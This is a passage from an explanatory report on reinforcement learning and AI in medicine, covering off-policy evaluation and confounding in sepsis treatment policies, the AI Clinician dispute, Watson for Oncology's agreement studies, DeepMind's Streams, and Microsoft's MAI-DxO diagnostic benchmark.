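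The profile comes almost entirely from successes that companies chose to publish, so it shows what the successful systems had in common but not how many others met the same conditions and failed. Nearly all the cases also come from a few very large companies, whose own employees usually measured the results. The main exception is a Chinese budget hotel chain, which tried a learner in five Shanghai hotels in 2015. The learner set only the average discount, a number the managers already understood, and an ordinary optimiser divided the rooms among types of customer. Revenue per available room rose by about 12% compared with similar hotels, and the chain adopted the system. Five hotels are a small sample, but the case suggests that a company can use a learner successfully without billions of records if it makes the decision simple enough.

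Rawat excludes robotics because other surveys cover it, so its absence from his list is not evidence of how well robots learn. Healthcare is absent because he found no confirmed deployment there. Hospitals make many repeated decisions, but they cannot easily or safely experiment with them, often cannot assign them at random, and may wait months to learn how a patient fared.

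## Learning treatment from patient records

Treating a patient in intensive care looks like a good problem for reinforcement learning, because doctors adjust drugs every few hours, each adjustment affects what the patient needs next, and the outcome that matters most comes at the end. But a program can't try out random doses on sick people, and nobody has a simulator of a critically ill patient accurate enough to practise on. Hospitals do have detailed records of what doctors did and how their patients fared.

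Alibaba could test any ordering policy by replaying its sales records, but developers can't test a treatment policy this way, because a patient's record shows only what happened after the treatment given. If a doctor gave a litre of fluid, the record doesn't show what would have happened after half a litre. Developers therefore rely on off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under a different one.

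### Few records match a new policy

YouTube's recommender weighted each past choice by how much more likely the new policy was to make it than the old one. A course of treatment is a series of choices, so these ratios multiply. The importance weight of one patient's record is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ),

where π and β are now the new policy's and the doctors' probabilities of choosing treatment aₜ for a patient in state sₜ. The product runs over every step in the record. The estimated value of the new policy is then

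V(π) ≈ (1/N) × Σₙ wₙRₙ,

where N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the total reward in patient n's record. With enough patients, and if the recorded states include everything that mattered, this gives the right answer on average. The number of patients it takes can be enormous.

Suppose a hospital has records of 17,000 patients with ten decisions each, and the new policy always chooses the same treatment in a given state. Its probability of doing what the doctor did is then either 1 or 0 at each step, so a single disagreement makes the whole product zero. If the policy agrees with the doctors half the time at each step, only (1/2)¹⁰ of the records, or 1 in 1,024, have a nonzero weight, which leaves about 17 patients. If β was also one half at every step, each of these patients has a weight of 1,024, and one more death among them raises the estimated death rate by six percentage points.

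*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested a learned policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, meaning that their doctors' treatment matched the policy throughout. A match was more likely in a short stay, which left fewer chances for the treatments to differ, so these patients had stayed for 3.7 four-hour intervals instead of the normal 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients throughout.

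The simplest estimates from these records were useless because they lay many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients brings an estimate back into range, but it also biases the result towards the patients whose treatment matched the policy being evaluated. By one such estimate, the best policy was never to give fluids or blood-pressure drugs. Only patients who had received neither matched this policy, and they were healthier to begin with.

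### Sicker patients receive more drugs

A related problem, called confounding, would remain even with millions of records. It arises when something affects both the treatment that patients receive and how they fare. The usual example is the severity of the illness. Suppose a drug reduces deaths among both mildly and severely ill patients, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| Patients | Number | Deaths |
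|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill, no drug | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Mildly ill, drug | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Severely ill, no drug | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Severely ill, drug | 80 | 32 (40%) |

In total, 33 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated ones. A program that ignored severity would estimate that the drug increases deaths.

A program that knows how ill each patient was can compare patients who were equally ill, but records never contain everything a doctor notices. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician's overall impression of a patient, which can change the treatment without appearing in the record. Importance weights don't solve this, because developers calculate β from the recorded state alone. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical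 test can show that the data include every such factor. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the data are complete enough in this respect.

Confounding is especially dangerous where doctors nearly always do the same thing. Policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. This happened because almost all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so the training data contained many bad outcomes after aggressive treatment and almost no examples of minimal treatment.

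### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is an attractive target because it is common and doctors disagree about how to treat it. Prajapati, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, report about 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021. Besides antibiotics, many patients need treatment to keep their blood pressure up, either fluids through a drip or vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can do harm, and the right balance is uncertain.

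In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that had learned this balance from patient records, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their main training data covered 17,083 intensive care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. They set aside a fifth of these to choose between models, and tested the final model on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

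They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, and each group became a state. Each of the two drugs could be withheld or given in one of four dose ranges, which made 25 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

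The team counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment and turned the counts into a table of probabilities that served as a rough simulator. The program started with a random policy, calculated the value of each treatment in each state, switched to the best ones, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. It could not use any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the data, which kept it fairly close to what doctors did. The team built 500 such models from different groupings of the patients and kept the one that scored highest on a cautious estimate of its value.

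On the other hospitals' records, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring the small discount for later rewards, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 22%, and 84.5 to about 8%. This would be a very large improvement in a field where, according to the same paper, attempts to find new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. The program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones.

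The team knew that a fixed policy would leave very few usable records, so for the evaluation they had the policy choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 choices. This gives every record some weight. But other things being equal, a single disagreement between doctor and policy still cuts a record's weight by a factor of more than 2,000, so the result still depends on the few patients whose doctors mostly chose the treatments the policy recommended.

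The publicity sounded more confident than the paper, which called for clinical trials. Imperial College London announced the result in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients* reported that the team planned a trial in British hospitals and was trying to commercialize the system.

### The dispute over its results

A few months later, Jeter, Josef and colleagues in Atlanta published a sharp critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They noticed that in most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors, and they thought this showed that something was wrong with either the model or the scoring. They also suspected that the program could score well simply by acting differently from the doctors in difficult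 cases, because the scoring would then give those patients' deaths almost no weight.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the score for the no-drug policy came only from the healthiest patients, so it could not be compared with the others. They added that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same bias, since it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors used. Their explanation of the no-drug score is right, and Gottesman and colleagues had found the same effect. But it also implies that this scoring method can rate a policy highly because the patients used to score it were healthier, rather than because the treatment was better. A policy that gives plenty of drugs avoids the crudest form of this error, but it could still match the doctors' decisions mainly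 on patients who were likely to survive.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour blocks. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average for the block may look normal, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

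The two groups disagreed more fundamentally about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to earn rewards during treatment, such as for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level. Their re-creation of the system recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model, trained on far fewer patients, and that one patient proves little. They also cited trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure or other short-term measurements reduced long-term survival. They had based the reward on survival because it is what patients care about.

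There is a case for rewarding either survival or blood pressure, and the choice is rarely so stark in games. Survival is very close to the real aim, but each patient provides only one such result after as many as 18 decisions, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them mattered. Blood pressure responds within minutes, but it is a proxy. OpenAI could check its Dota proxy against match results, but a hospital does not have nearly as many outcomes to check against.

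As evidence that their simulator was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues reported that it predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' own policy, when the actual rate was 22.5%. The close match suggests that the calculations were done correctly, but it tests only the policy that produced the data and can't show what would happen under a different one.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the program's advice is also weaker than it looks. Before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of chart for a similar policy, plotting deaths against the gap between the actual and the recommended dose. The chart had a persuasive U shape, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. But they also got a U for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually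 meant that the patient had received a large dose, and patients who receive large doses tend to be very ill.

Another of their tests raises doubts about the states themselves. They sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a policy, then repeated the process, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. If such an arbitrary choice changes most of the advice, it is hard to believe it reflects something real about the patients.

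Three of the AI Clinician's developers also co-wrote the 2018 critique. They then helped to write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which concludes that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because more records are available to evaluate a policy that is close to the doctors' own. Komorowski and colleagues, in their reply to Jeter, described their system as "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

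### Tests since then

Later trials have tested part of the AI Clinician's advice, but not the program itself. Nguyen and colleagues review randomised trials in which some patients got less fluid than others and, in one trial, also got vasopressors earlier. Death rates were similar in both groups. This doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which was supposed to tailor doses to each patient rather than give everyone less fluid. In a more recent trial, doctors tailored treatment by giving extra fluid only to patients who responded to it, which shortened the time patients needed organ support. But the results of these trials make a fall in deaths from 22% to 8% look very unlikely.

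Some researchers have moved to narrower decisions, such as when to start a single drug. Far more patient records match a rule for that decision than a rule that chooses among 25 combinations every four hours. In 2025 a study in *JAMA* used reinforcement learning to find when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving the standard one. The learned rule would have started it in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and generally earlier. Among patients in the validation data, the odds of dying in hospital were about 19% lower when doctors had acted as the rule advised. However, the doctors chose which patients to treat differently, so confounding could account for some or all of the difference.

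In a 2022 safety study, the Imperial team defined four kinds of hazardous decision and used old patient records to compare the AI Clinician with doctors. The program made fewer hazardous decisions of three kinds, with no clear difference in the fourth. Changing the reward to penalise such decisions made it safer still without lowering its estimated performance. This approach is useful, but it depends on experts thinking of the relevant hazards, much as the cooling controllers depended on managers' lists of constraints.

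A doctor would also decide whether to follow the program's recommendations. The team tested how doctors would respond in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin and an actor playing the nurse. Doctors rejected 92% of the recommendations that the researchers had designed to be unsafe, but also 29% of the safe ones. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, which used 24 patient scenarios, found that the AI's suggestions clearly influenced the doses doctors chose, and that adding a simple explanation made no further difference. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. So even if the policy were excellent, patients' treatment would depend on both its advice and their doctor's judgement, and only a trial could measure the combined effect.

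Researchers can judge treatment decisions without waiting to see which patients die. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts scored a grid of possible doses for each case, and the highest-scoring option counted as the best decision. This is a quick way to evaluate decisions, but it can't show that a program has discovered something the experts don't know, which was the original hope.

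The same gap exists elsewhere in intensive care. In *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) describe learned policies for sedation and for setting ventilators, with promising results mainly from old records. In May 2026 Nguyen and colleagues still called the absence of randomised trials a major barrier to using AI clinicians. Such trials are expensive because death rates vary by chance, so detecting a small improvement takes many patients. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 12,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%. By this report's definitions, the AI Clinician has stalled as a product, although researchers continue to learn from it.

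### Which records are worth having

A simulation in Rawat's survey shows that more records of the same kind would not necessarily help. In the simulation, a shop chooses discounts and customers remember them, so generous discounts make it harder to sell at full price later. Rawat tried to rank six pricing policies using only sales logs, then compared the ranking with the policies' true values, which he could calculate because he had written the simulator.

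One of his methods was fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict the total future reward of each action if the shop follows the new policy from then on. He first gave it a log in which the shop had picked every discount at random. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was −0.04, no better than guessing. Random discounts average out, so customers in this log always expected a middling discount. The best policy was never to offer a discount, and under that policy customers would soon expect none. Three quarters of the situations the shop would then meet lay at or beyond the extreme edge of the log.

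Rawat then used a log of the same size from seven past policies, each with some randomness. Some had been generous for long periods and others had not, so the log covered a much wider range of customer expectations. The correlation rose to 0.70, and the average loss from picking the wrong policy fell from 0.21 to 0.04. But estimates that relied on importance weights alone still ranked the policies no better than chance.

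Hospitals have different habits, so pooling their records might help in the same way. But Rawat's logs recorded everything that affected sales, whereas patient records don't capture everything that affects health. Hospitals with different habits also tend to have different patients, and more variety in treatment helps little if nobody can separate the effects of treatment from those of illness.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how easily confounding can make a learned policy look better than doctors. Using records from 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, the program had to choose drugs to prevent further clots, once early in treatment and again at discharge. Even with only two decisions, the effective sample size for importance weighting was 0.21% of the records, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation instead. The reward depended mainly on a disability score after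 three months, from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101, a small but highly statistically significant margin.

The disability score, however, mostly reflects how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's score from their condition on arrival, and used only the difference from this prediction as the reward. A patient expected to score 4 who ends up at 3 then counts as a success, and one expected to score 1 who ends up at 2 counts as a failure, even though the raw score would rate the second patient's outcome as better. With this correction and a similar one for early deterioration, the advantage shrank to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. The correction may also remove around a quarter of any real benefit, but that is too little to explain why the advantage fell by three quarters.

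### Learning during care

The surest way to break the link between illness and treatment is to assign treatments at random. This is acceptable when the choices are harmless, as with prompts on a phone. A program can decide at random whether to suggest a walk, record the exact probability, and count the steps that follow. Its data then include the probabilities that hospital records lack, and severity can't bias the comparison because it didn't affect the decision.

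A walking app called HeartSteps did this several times a day for six weeks. In results published in 2019, a suggestion at the start of the study increased steps in the next half hour by about 66%, but the effect faded as people got used to the messages. This makes learning harder than one might expect with such harmless prompts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* notes that a badly timed prompt can make people delete the app, and that people and technology change between studies. A program may have only a few hundred chances to learn about a person, and what it learned from earlier users may no longer apply.

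Some trials have nevertheless gone well. In 2024 researchers reported on a program that learned which kinds of text message persuaded people with diabetes to take their medicine, as measured by electronic pill bottles. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in the control group. But there were only 60 participants, and the control group received no messages, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the program's learning and how much from simply being reminded.

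A trial published in 2022 compared a reinforcement learning program with the standard course of weekly 45-minute calls with a therapist. It involved 278 patients with chronic back pain in the health system for American veterans. Each week, the program chose whether each patient in its group should have a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or an automated message, based on how they had responded so far. After three months the program's patients were doing no worse than the standard group, although therapists had spent less than half as much time on them. After six months, 37% of the program's patients had a meaningful reduction in disability, compared with 19% of the others. A few hundred patients were enough for the program to work because it chose among three safe options and received feedback from the patients every week.

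Insulin dosing is riskier than a phone call, but the feedback is just as useful. Doctors know roughly what blood glucose should be and can measure it many times a day, so, as Gottesman and colleagues observe, a program could earn a reward at every step for keeping it in range. In 2023 a team in China reported in *Nature Medicine* on a program that had learned insulin dosing from the records of more than 27,000 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. When the team tried it on 16 patients under medical supervision, the patients' average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no comparison group, and hospital treatment usually lowers glucose anyway, so it shows that the program can dose insulin acceptably but not that it does so better than a doctor.

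## IBM Watson and DeepMind Health in hospitals

The sepsis programs learned from what had happened to patients, whereas IBM taught Watson cancer care mainly from what leading specialists would recommend. Using recommendations is quicker than waiting to see which patients survive, but it does not show whether the recommendations are right. Watson had not faced this problem on *Jeopardy!*, where every clue had a known correct response.

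### How Watson answered a clue

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, give the example of a clue about a chess manoeuvre from the 1500s that sped up the game and involves two pieces of the same colour. Watson handled such a clue roughly like this:

1. It looked for the word that names the kind of answer wanted, here "maneuver", and split complicated clues into parts.
2. It searched its stored documents for candidate answers, often hundreds of them. For this clue they might include "castling" and "en passant".
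3. It retrieved more passages about each candidate, and over 100 separate scoring methods rated this evidence. One might check whether castling is a manoeuvre, and another whether the dates fit.
4. It combined each candidate's scores into a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer was correct.
5. It pressed the buzzer if its best candidate's confidence was above a threshold, which depended on the state of the game.

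A slide presentation by IBM Research (2010) puts the total for one question at thousands of pieces of evidence and hundreds of thousands of scores. In simplified form, the fourth step is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·x)),

where x is the list of scores for a candidate and β is a list of weights, one for each score. If the weighted scores for castling add up to 2, its confidence is 0.88. If those for en passant add up to −1, its confidence is 0.27. The real system applied several such formulas in stages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* explains.

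IBM calculated these weights from about 25,000 old clues whose correct responses were known. Each candidate response could be marked right or wrong, so training could give more weight to the scoring methods that tended to favour right responses.

The archive also let the developers test any change quickly. They measured precision, the share of attempted clues that Watson answered correctly, because contestants lose money for wrong responses. The goal was to attempt about 70% of clues with a precision above 80%, in three seconds or less. Good confidence estimates make this much easier. A program that knows the answer to only 40% of clues can still attempt half of all clues with 80% precision if it can tell which ones it knows. Ferrucci and colleagues preferred this measure to match results because the outcome of a few games depends too much on luck and betting. The work took almost four years,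 according to project leader David Ferrucci (2013).

### Specialists in place of the answer key

In February 2013 IBM, the insurer WellPoint and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York announced Watson's first commercial medical products, just within the two years IBM had given itself. Watson for Oncology became the best known. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended".

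Patient records don't show which treatment would have been best, so they couldn't train Watson the way old Jeopardy! clues had. Specialists at Sloan Kettering supplied the answers instead. In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that much of the training had used invented patients. The number of training cases ranged from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer, and for some cancers only one or two specialists provided the recommendations.

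Doctors can reasonably invent cases to cover rare combinations of symptoms and to give current advice where old records show outdated treatments. But if the same few doctors write both the case and the answer, the program can learn only to reproduce their judgement. A hundred such cases are also very few compared with 25,000 clues, given that cancer treatment is no simpler than a quiz.

The documents also described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. In one case, Watson suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against its use in patients with severe bleeding. Sloan Kettering told STAT it believed this came from a test of the system, not the care of a real patient, and STAT found no report of harm to patients. IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to feedback, with 11 software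 releases in the previous year, and had added national treatment guidelines. Tests are meant to find bad advice, so the example alone proves little. It is more worrying that the documents dated from 2017, when hospitals in several countries were already using the product.

### The project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on a separate adviser, which began with leukaemia. The centre spent $62.1 million on the project before abandoning it. Auditors found that the project had sidestepped the University of Texas System's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* reports that it had also bypassed the centre's normal approval process for information technology.

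The auditors expressly gave no opinion on the system's scientific basis or effectiveness. IBM said the research had succeeded and that the centre could probably have put the adviser into use. The audit is therefore much better evidence of poor management than of poor AI. It does show one practical obstacle, because MD Anderson moved to a new electronic records system during the project and nobody updated the adviser to work with it. A hospital program is of little use if staff have to type in every patient's history by hand, a problem that a quiz program avoids because it uses only its own stored documents.

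### What the agreement studies measured

Hospitals that tried Watson for Oncology usually tested it by comparing its advice with the decisions of their own tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss each patient together. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from three countries:

| Cases | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
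| India | 81% (colon) | 96% (lung) |
| Thailand, past patients | 56% (cervical) | 94% (rectal) |
| Thailand, new patients | 63% (ovarian) | 95% (colon) |
| China | 79% (breast) | 97% (lung) |

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and found overall agreement of a little over 80%. Averages can hide lower agreement for some groups of patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement for 250 patients in Shanghai, but only 72% for those with stage II rectal cancer.

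The results also depend on what counts as agreement. Most studies counted a match if the board's choice appeared under either "Recommended" or "For consideration". *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) found agreement at a Korean hospital in fewer than half of cases when only "Recommended" counted, and in nearly nine out of ten when both did. A program can raise its score on the looser measure by listing more options, without making its advice more useful.

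In the Indian breast cancer study, Watson's advice agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions. The board then reconsidered the cases of disagreement without seeing that advice, and agreement rose to 93%. Reconsidering was fair, because treatments had changed since some of the original decisions. But the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so agreement could not fall. If it had reconsidered every case, it might also have changed some decisions that had agreed with Watson's advice.

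Even 93% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because many cancer decisions follow standard guidelines and a much simpler program can match the doctors most of the time. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists one such program, MATE, which was built around treatment guidelines and also agreed with a breast cancer team in 93% of cases.

### Why agreement cannot show that patients do better

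If Watson and the board choose the same treatment, the patient's outcome will be the same whoever made the choice. Any difference has to come from the cases where they disagree:

survival with Watson − survival with the board = (1 − c) × (s_W − s_B).

Here c is the share of cases in which they agree, and s_W and s_B are the survival rates that Watson's choices and the board's choices would produce in the remaining cases.

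Suppose Watson and the board agree on treatment for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of the other 100 would survive with the board's treatment. If 75 of those 100 would survive with Watson's, following its advice would save 15 more lives. If only 45 would, following it would lead to 15 more deaths. Agreement is 90% in both cases. At 100% agreement, Watson could not improve anyone's treatment, though it might save the doctors time.

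The rate also counts all disagreements equally, whether they concern two drugs that work about equally well or a drug that could kill a bleeding patient. Some disagreements were not about medicine. The main reason in China was cost, and in Thailand it was often a difference between regional guidelines. A program trained in New York could therefore score lower in Bangkok for advice that was sound in New York, or score higher by making the same mistake as the local doctors.

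*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) went further and examined how agreement between Watson and doctors related to the prognosis of patients with stomach cancer. This is closer to the right question, but the result is open to the same confounding as the AI Clinician's, since doctors may depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it. A randomised trial of Watson's advice would have avoided this confounding.

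Measuring agreement still makes sense if the goal is to spread expertise. A small hospital without a lung cancer specialist might benefit from imitating Sloan Kettering, and a program that reliably reproduced Sloan Kettering's decisions would be valuable there even if it never improved on them. But most of these studies took place at hospitals that had their own expert boards. To support using the program in small hospitals, researchers would have had to show that doctors there made better decisions with it.

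In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions for the division. Watson for Oncology was not among the products IBM listed in the sale, which covered health data, drug information and medical imaging. About 230 hospitals had used IBM's cancer products by 2018, so Watson for Oncology, unlike the MD Anderson adviser, was deployed. When it ended, there was no good evidence that it had helped or harmed patients.

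### Streams and the kidney alerts

DeepMind announced its health division in February 2016, a few weeks before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Its main product was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses at the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. The app warned them when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal if staff notice it too late.

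The warnings in Streams came from a rule that England's National Health Service had already told hospitals to adopt. They did not use the methods behind AlphaGo. The rule compares a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, with the patient's earlier results. A ratio of at least 1.5 triggers an alert, and ratios of 2 and 3 mark more serious stages. For example, if a patient's creatinine is usually 80 micromoles per litre and rises to 130, the ratio is about 1.6, which triggers an alert at the lowest stage. DeepMind contributed the software that sent this alert to the right person's phone along with the patient's other results.

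An evaluation published in 2019 compared emergency patients at the Royal Free before and after the Streams app was introduced, using another hospital as a control. Staff recognised 97% of kidney injury cases, up from 88%, and the average cost of an admission fell. The share of patients whose kidneys recovered did not clearly improve, so the app's benefit to patients remained uncertain.

The Royal Free had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test the Streams app. In July 2017 Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital group had broken data protection law, partly because it had not properly told patients about this use. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the health service and its data rules were. The hospitals could keep using Streams, but the ruling damaged trust. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams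 team would move to Google. This increased suspicion because DeepMind had promised to keep patients' data separate from Google's services.

Each new hospital also had to connect its laboratory and patient records to the app. Meanwhile, hospitals were buying large electronic records systems that could include similar alerts, which probably made a separate app harder to justify. In August 2021, as Google broke up its health division, it confirmed that it would shut down Streams, which had been in use for over four years. The quality of the app's alerts doesn't seem to have influenced the decision.

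### The kidney-injury predictor

In separate research, DeepMind trained a neural network to predict kidney injury, using the records of about 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It reported in *Nature* in July 2019 that the network predicted 56% of kidney injuries in hospital up to 48 hours in advance, and 90% of those severe enough to need dialysis later. The network gave two false alarms for every correct one.

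In this case, the developers could mark every prediction right or wrong, much as IBM had done with old clues, because a later blood test shows whether a patient's kidneys were injured. This makes the accuracy figures easier to believe than most estimates of how well a treatment policy would work. However, only about 6% of the patients were women, and the network worked less well for them.

Records also can't show whether an early warning would prevent injuries. Doctors would need to know what to do in those 48 hours, and the two false alarms could lead to unnecessary treatment. DeepMind never announced that the predictor had gone into Streams or any other product in routine use. By the definitions used here, it stalled after a demonstration on old records. Another DeepMind system, developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, matched leading specialists at deciding from eye scans how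 urgently patients needed referral, but this was also tested on past patients.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Microsoft has since built a test for medical AI that is much more like a game. Most earlier medical AI received a patient's symptoms, test results and scans all at once (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). Nori, Daswani and colleagues instead turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025).

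A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals only what each question or test would have uncovered. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests to discourage ordering all of them.

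Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and a third objects to tests that cost too much. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

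Much of the accuracy came from the underlying model. In the 2025 version of the study, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850, and the panel raised this to 81.9% at $4,735. Microsoft published the final study in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians with references |
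|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Physicians without textbooks or online references scored 22% on the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The 2025 version compared the system only with doctors who weren't allowed to look anything up, which made its lead look larger. The system still has a very large lead over doctors with references, and the emergency cases show that this lead doesn't depend on unusual cases. But the physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice they would send many of these patients to a specialist.

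The benchmark has most of what Watson for Oncology lacked. Every case has a known diagnosis, which a biopsy or another test can often confirm. The gatekeeper can simulate responses to any line of questioning. Each attempt costs about 15 cents in computing, so developers can try many versions of a system. The developers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had settled on a design, which guards against tuning the system to the test.

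The simulator is not exact, though, because the gatekeeper invents a plausible result when someone orders a test that the real patient never had. Nori and colleagues chose this because players had been able to infer from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged only eight as possible problems and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. Still, the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result, so its results may fit the diagnosis better than those of real tests, which are sometimes misleading.

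None of the journal cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, which matter a great deal in ordinary practice. If 10 of 1,000 tired patients have a serious disease, a system that wrongly suspects one in 20 of the others will raise about 50 false alarms, and each may lead to more tests. The benchmark includes the price of those tests but not the pain, risk or delay they cause. It also stops at the diagnosis, before treatment.

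MAI-DxO is an impressive demonstration, but it has not yet had a field trial. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will test the system on people who describe their symptoms badly or turn out to have nothing wrong with them. But the comparison will again measure only agreement with physicians, unless the researchers also follow the patients long enough to find out who was right.

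## Mathematics and algorithms, where answers can be checked

Microsoft could mark diagnoses in its benchmark only because doctors had already published the correct ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer that nobody has seen before. For example, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 × 97 works. A procedure that automatically decides whether an answer is correct is called a verifier. With a good verifier, a learning program can make millions of attempts, have each one marked with little computation, and harm nobody when it is wrong. Little useful work is more like a game than this, and DeepMind's first success in this area came from turning a problem into an actual game.

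### AlphaTensor's single-player game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance when they run neural networks. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way that uses seven multiplications but more additions. His method saves time on large matrices because each of the four entries can itself be a big block of numbers, and multiplying blocks takes far longer than adding them.

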